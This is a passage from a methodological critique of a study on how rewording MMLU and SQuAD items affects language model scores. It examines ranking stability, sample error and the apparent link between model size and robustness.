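Kostić and colleagues conclude that language models depend more on particular words than on grammatical structure. On MMLU, replacing words lowered scores nearly five times as much as rearranging sentences, but the reworded answer options account for an unknown part of that difference. On SQuAD, which has no answer options, the average drops in F1 were much closer, at 3.38 for replacing words and 2.72 for rearranging sentences. Replacing words still lowered F1 more for 19 of the 23 models. The four exceptions are all Gemma models, and the two smallest of them lost clearly more from rearranged sentences.

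The two methods also changed different amounts of text. Llama could replace words throughout a passage and question, but it could rearrange a sentence only if one of the eight patterns fitted, and then only in the main clause. The larger drop could therefore come from the amount of text changed rather than the type of change. A fairer test would match the two versions for the share of text altered, or for how far people judge them to be from the original.

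Other studies disagree on whether synonyms or reordering has the larger effect. In Tang's small sample of Chinese questions, synonyms changed the answer somewhat more often than reordering did. Romanou and colleagues found that scores were less than a point worse with rearranged sentences than with replaced words.

Synonyms could also matter on SQuAD in particular because they can reduce the number of words the question and passage share. If Llama changed "televised" to "broadcast" in the question and to "aired" in the passage, a model that relies on matching words would have one fewer match to use. Using the same synonym in both places would preserve the match. Kostić and colleagues don't report how often each happened.

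The average loss of 3.38 F1 points is close to the 3.15 that BERT lost on neutral paraphrases in 2019. The similarity may be a coincidence, because the 2019 test changed only the question and kept only versions that two people had accepted.

### Whether rankings are less stable on SQuAD

Both kinds of rewording left the order of the 23 models almost unchanged on MMLU. Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair, was 0.98 after replacing words and 0.99 after rearranging sentences. On SQuAD, it was 0.93 and 0.87. The 23 models form 253 pairs, so these values mean that replacing words reversed the order of about 3 pairs on MMLU and about 9 on SQuAD, while rearranging sentences reversed about 16 on SQuAD. For example, GPT-4.1-Nano fell from 8th to 12th on SQuAD after words were replaced.

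Kostić and colleagues take this as evidence that leaderboards for complex tasks are fragile. But two features of the SQuAD sample would make its rankings less stable regardless of the rewording.

Seven of the models had an original SQuAD F1 between 88.9 and 90.7, so a difference of a point or two in how much they lost was enough to reorder them. The sample was also small. Miller, Krauth and colleagues found a margin of error of 0.6 points either way for SQuAD scores on 7,938 questions, which corresponds to about 1.7 points on 1,000, nearly the width of the whole group. Five models were also close together on MMLU, between 80.0% and 81.4%, but with 15,858 questions the margin on each of those scores is only 0.6 points.

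All the models answered the same questions, which removes part of the error from comparisons between them, but the error from each model's own changed answers remains. For the largest Qwen model, at least about 115 exact-match results switched, and random differences on that scale give its drop a margin of error of about ±2 points.

Rewording caused large drops on MMLU, but they were similar for most models, so the ranking barely changed. Every model that started above 60% lost between 7.6 and 10.2 points. Repeatedly drawing 1,000 MMLU questions at random would show how often tau falls to the SQuAD level.

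### Model size

Kostić and colleagues also found that larger models lost more points on MMLU. The correlation between a model's size (on a logarithmic scale) and its drop in score was 0.84 for replaced words and 0.72 for rearranged sentences. On SQuAD the correlations were negative, −0.47 and −0.79, so larger models lost less. They conclude that the effect of size depends on the task, and that larger models can be more fragile.

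On MMLU, much of this arises because guessing alone scores about 25%. The 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 originally scored 25.7%, so it had little room to fall, and it lost 0.9 points. The table shows the drop divided by the original score above chance for three families of models.

| Model | Parameters | MMLU accuracy | Drop in points, words replaced | Share of above-chance score lost |
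|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1 billion | 38.8 | 2.7 | 20% |
| Gemma 3 | 4 billion | 57.2 | 5.7 | 18% |
| Gemma 3 | 27 billion | 76.5 | 9.5 | 18% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 58.0 | 7.0 | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 62.8 | 8.1 | 21% |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 80.4 | 9.3 | 17% |
| Qwen 3 | 4 billion | 66.0 | 9.7 | 24% |
| Qwen 3 | 30 billion | 77.2 | 8.4 | 16% |
| Qwen 3 | 235 billion | 85.5 | 9.4 | 16% |

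The largest Gemma model in the table lost more than three times as many points as the smallest. As a share of their above-chance scores, the two lost about the same amount, and the large Llama and Qwen models lost less than the small ones. Apart from the two models that scored at or below chance, every model in the study lost between 15% and 24% of its above-chance score.

Such a narrow range could mean that the rewording spoiled the same questions for every model, or that the models are about equally sensitive to unfamiliar wording. The published data could distinguish between these explanations. Nearly all the models that had answered a spoiled question correctly should get the reworded version wrong, whereas models that are sensitive to wording should fail on different questions from one another.

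The claim that larger models are more robust on SQuAD also depends on the scale. After the lexical rewording, Mistral Large lost 2.8 points of F1 and the smallest Gemma model lost 2.6. But Mistral Large started at 93.4, so its shortfall from 100 grew by 42%, while the Gemma model started at 36.0 and its shortfall grew by 4%.

Cohen-Inger and colleagues found a similar pattern on MMLU with the options unchanged. Their fitted line for Claude's version predicts a loss of about 1.3% for a model with 1 billion parameters and 3.3% for one with 27 billion. They note that low-scoring models have less room for a detectable drop, so the same floor probably affects their result.

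By contrast, Lunardi and colleagues found that among their larger models, the more accurate ones were also more consistent. Choi also tested the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. On knowledge questions, its typical spread in accuracy across three wordings was 10.4 points, almost the same as the 70-billion-parameter version's 10.7. On mathematics, the larger version had a smaller spread, 7.4 points compared with 11.5.

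Larger models do not always have a smaller spread, however. On the same mathematics questions, the spread was 4.5 points for a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters and 6.1 points for one with 30 billion.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, both from 2025, are the newest models in any of these experiments, and Romanou and colleagues changed only the questions when testing them. Neither was tested on the lexical version of MMLU with reworded options, so there is no evidence on whether an option such as "Ladder of necessities" would cause them difficulty, as it did for GPT-5-mini.
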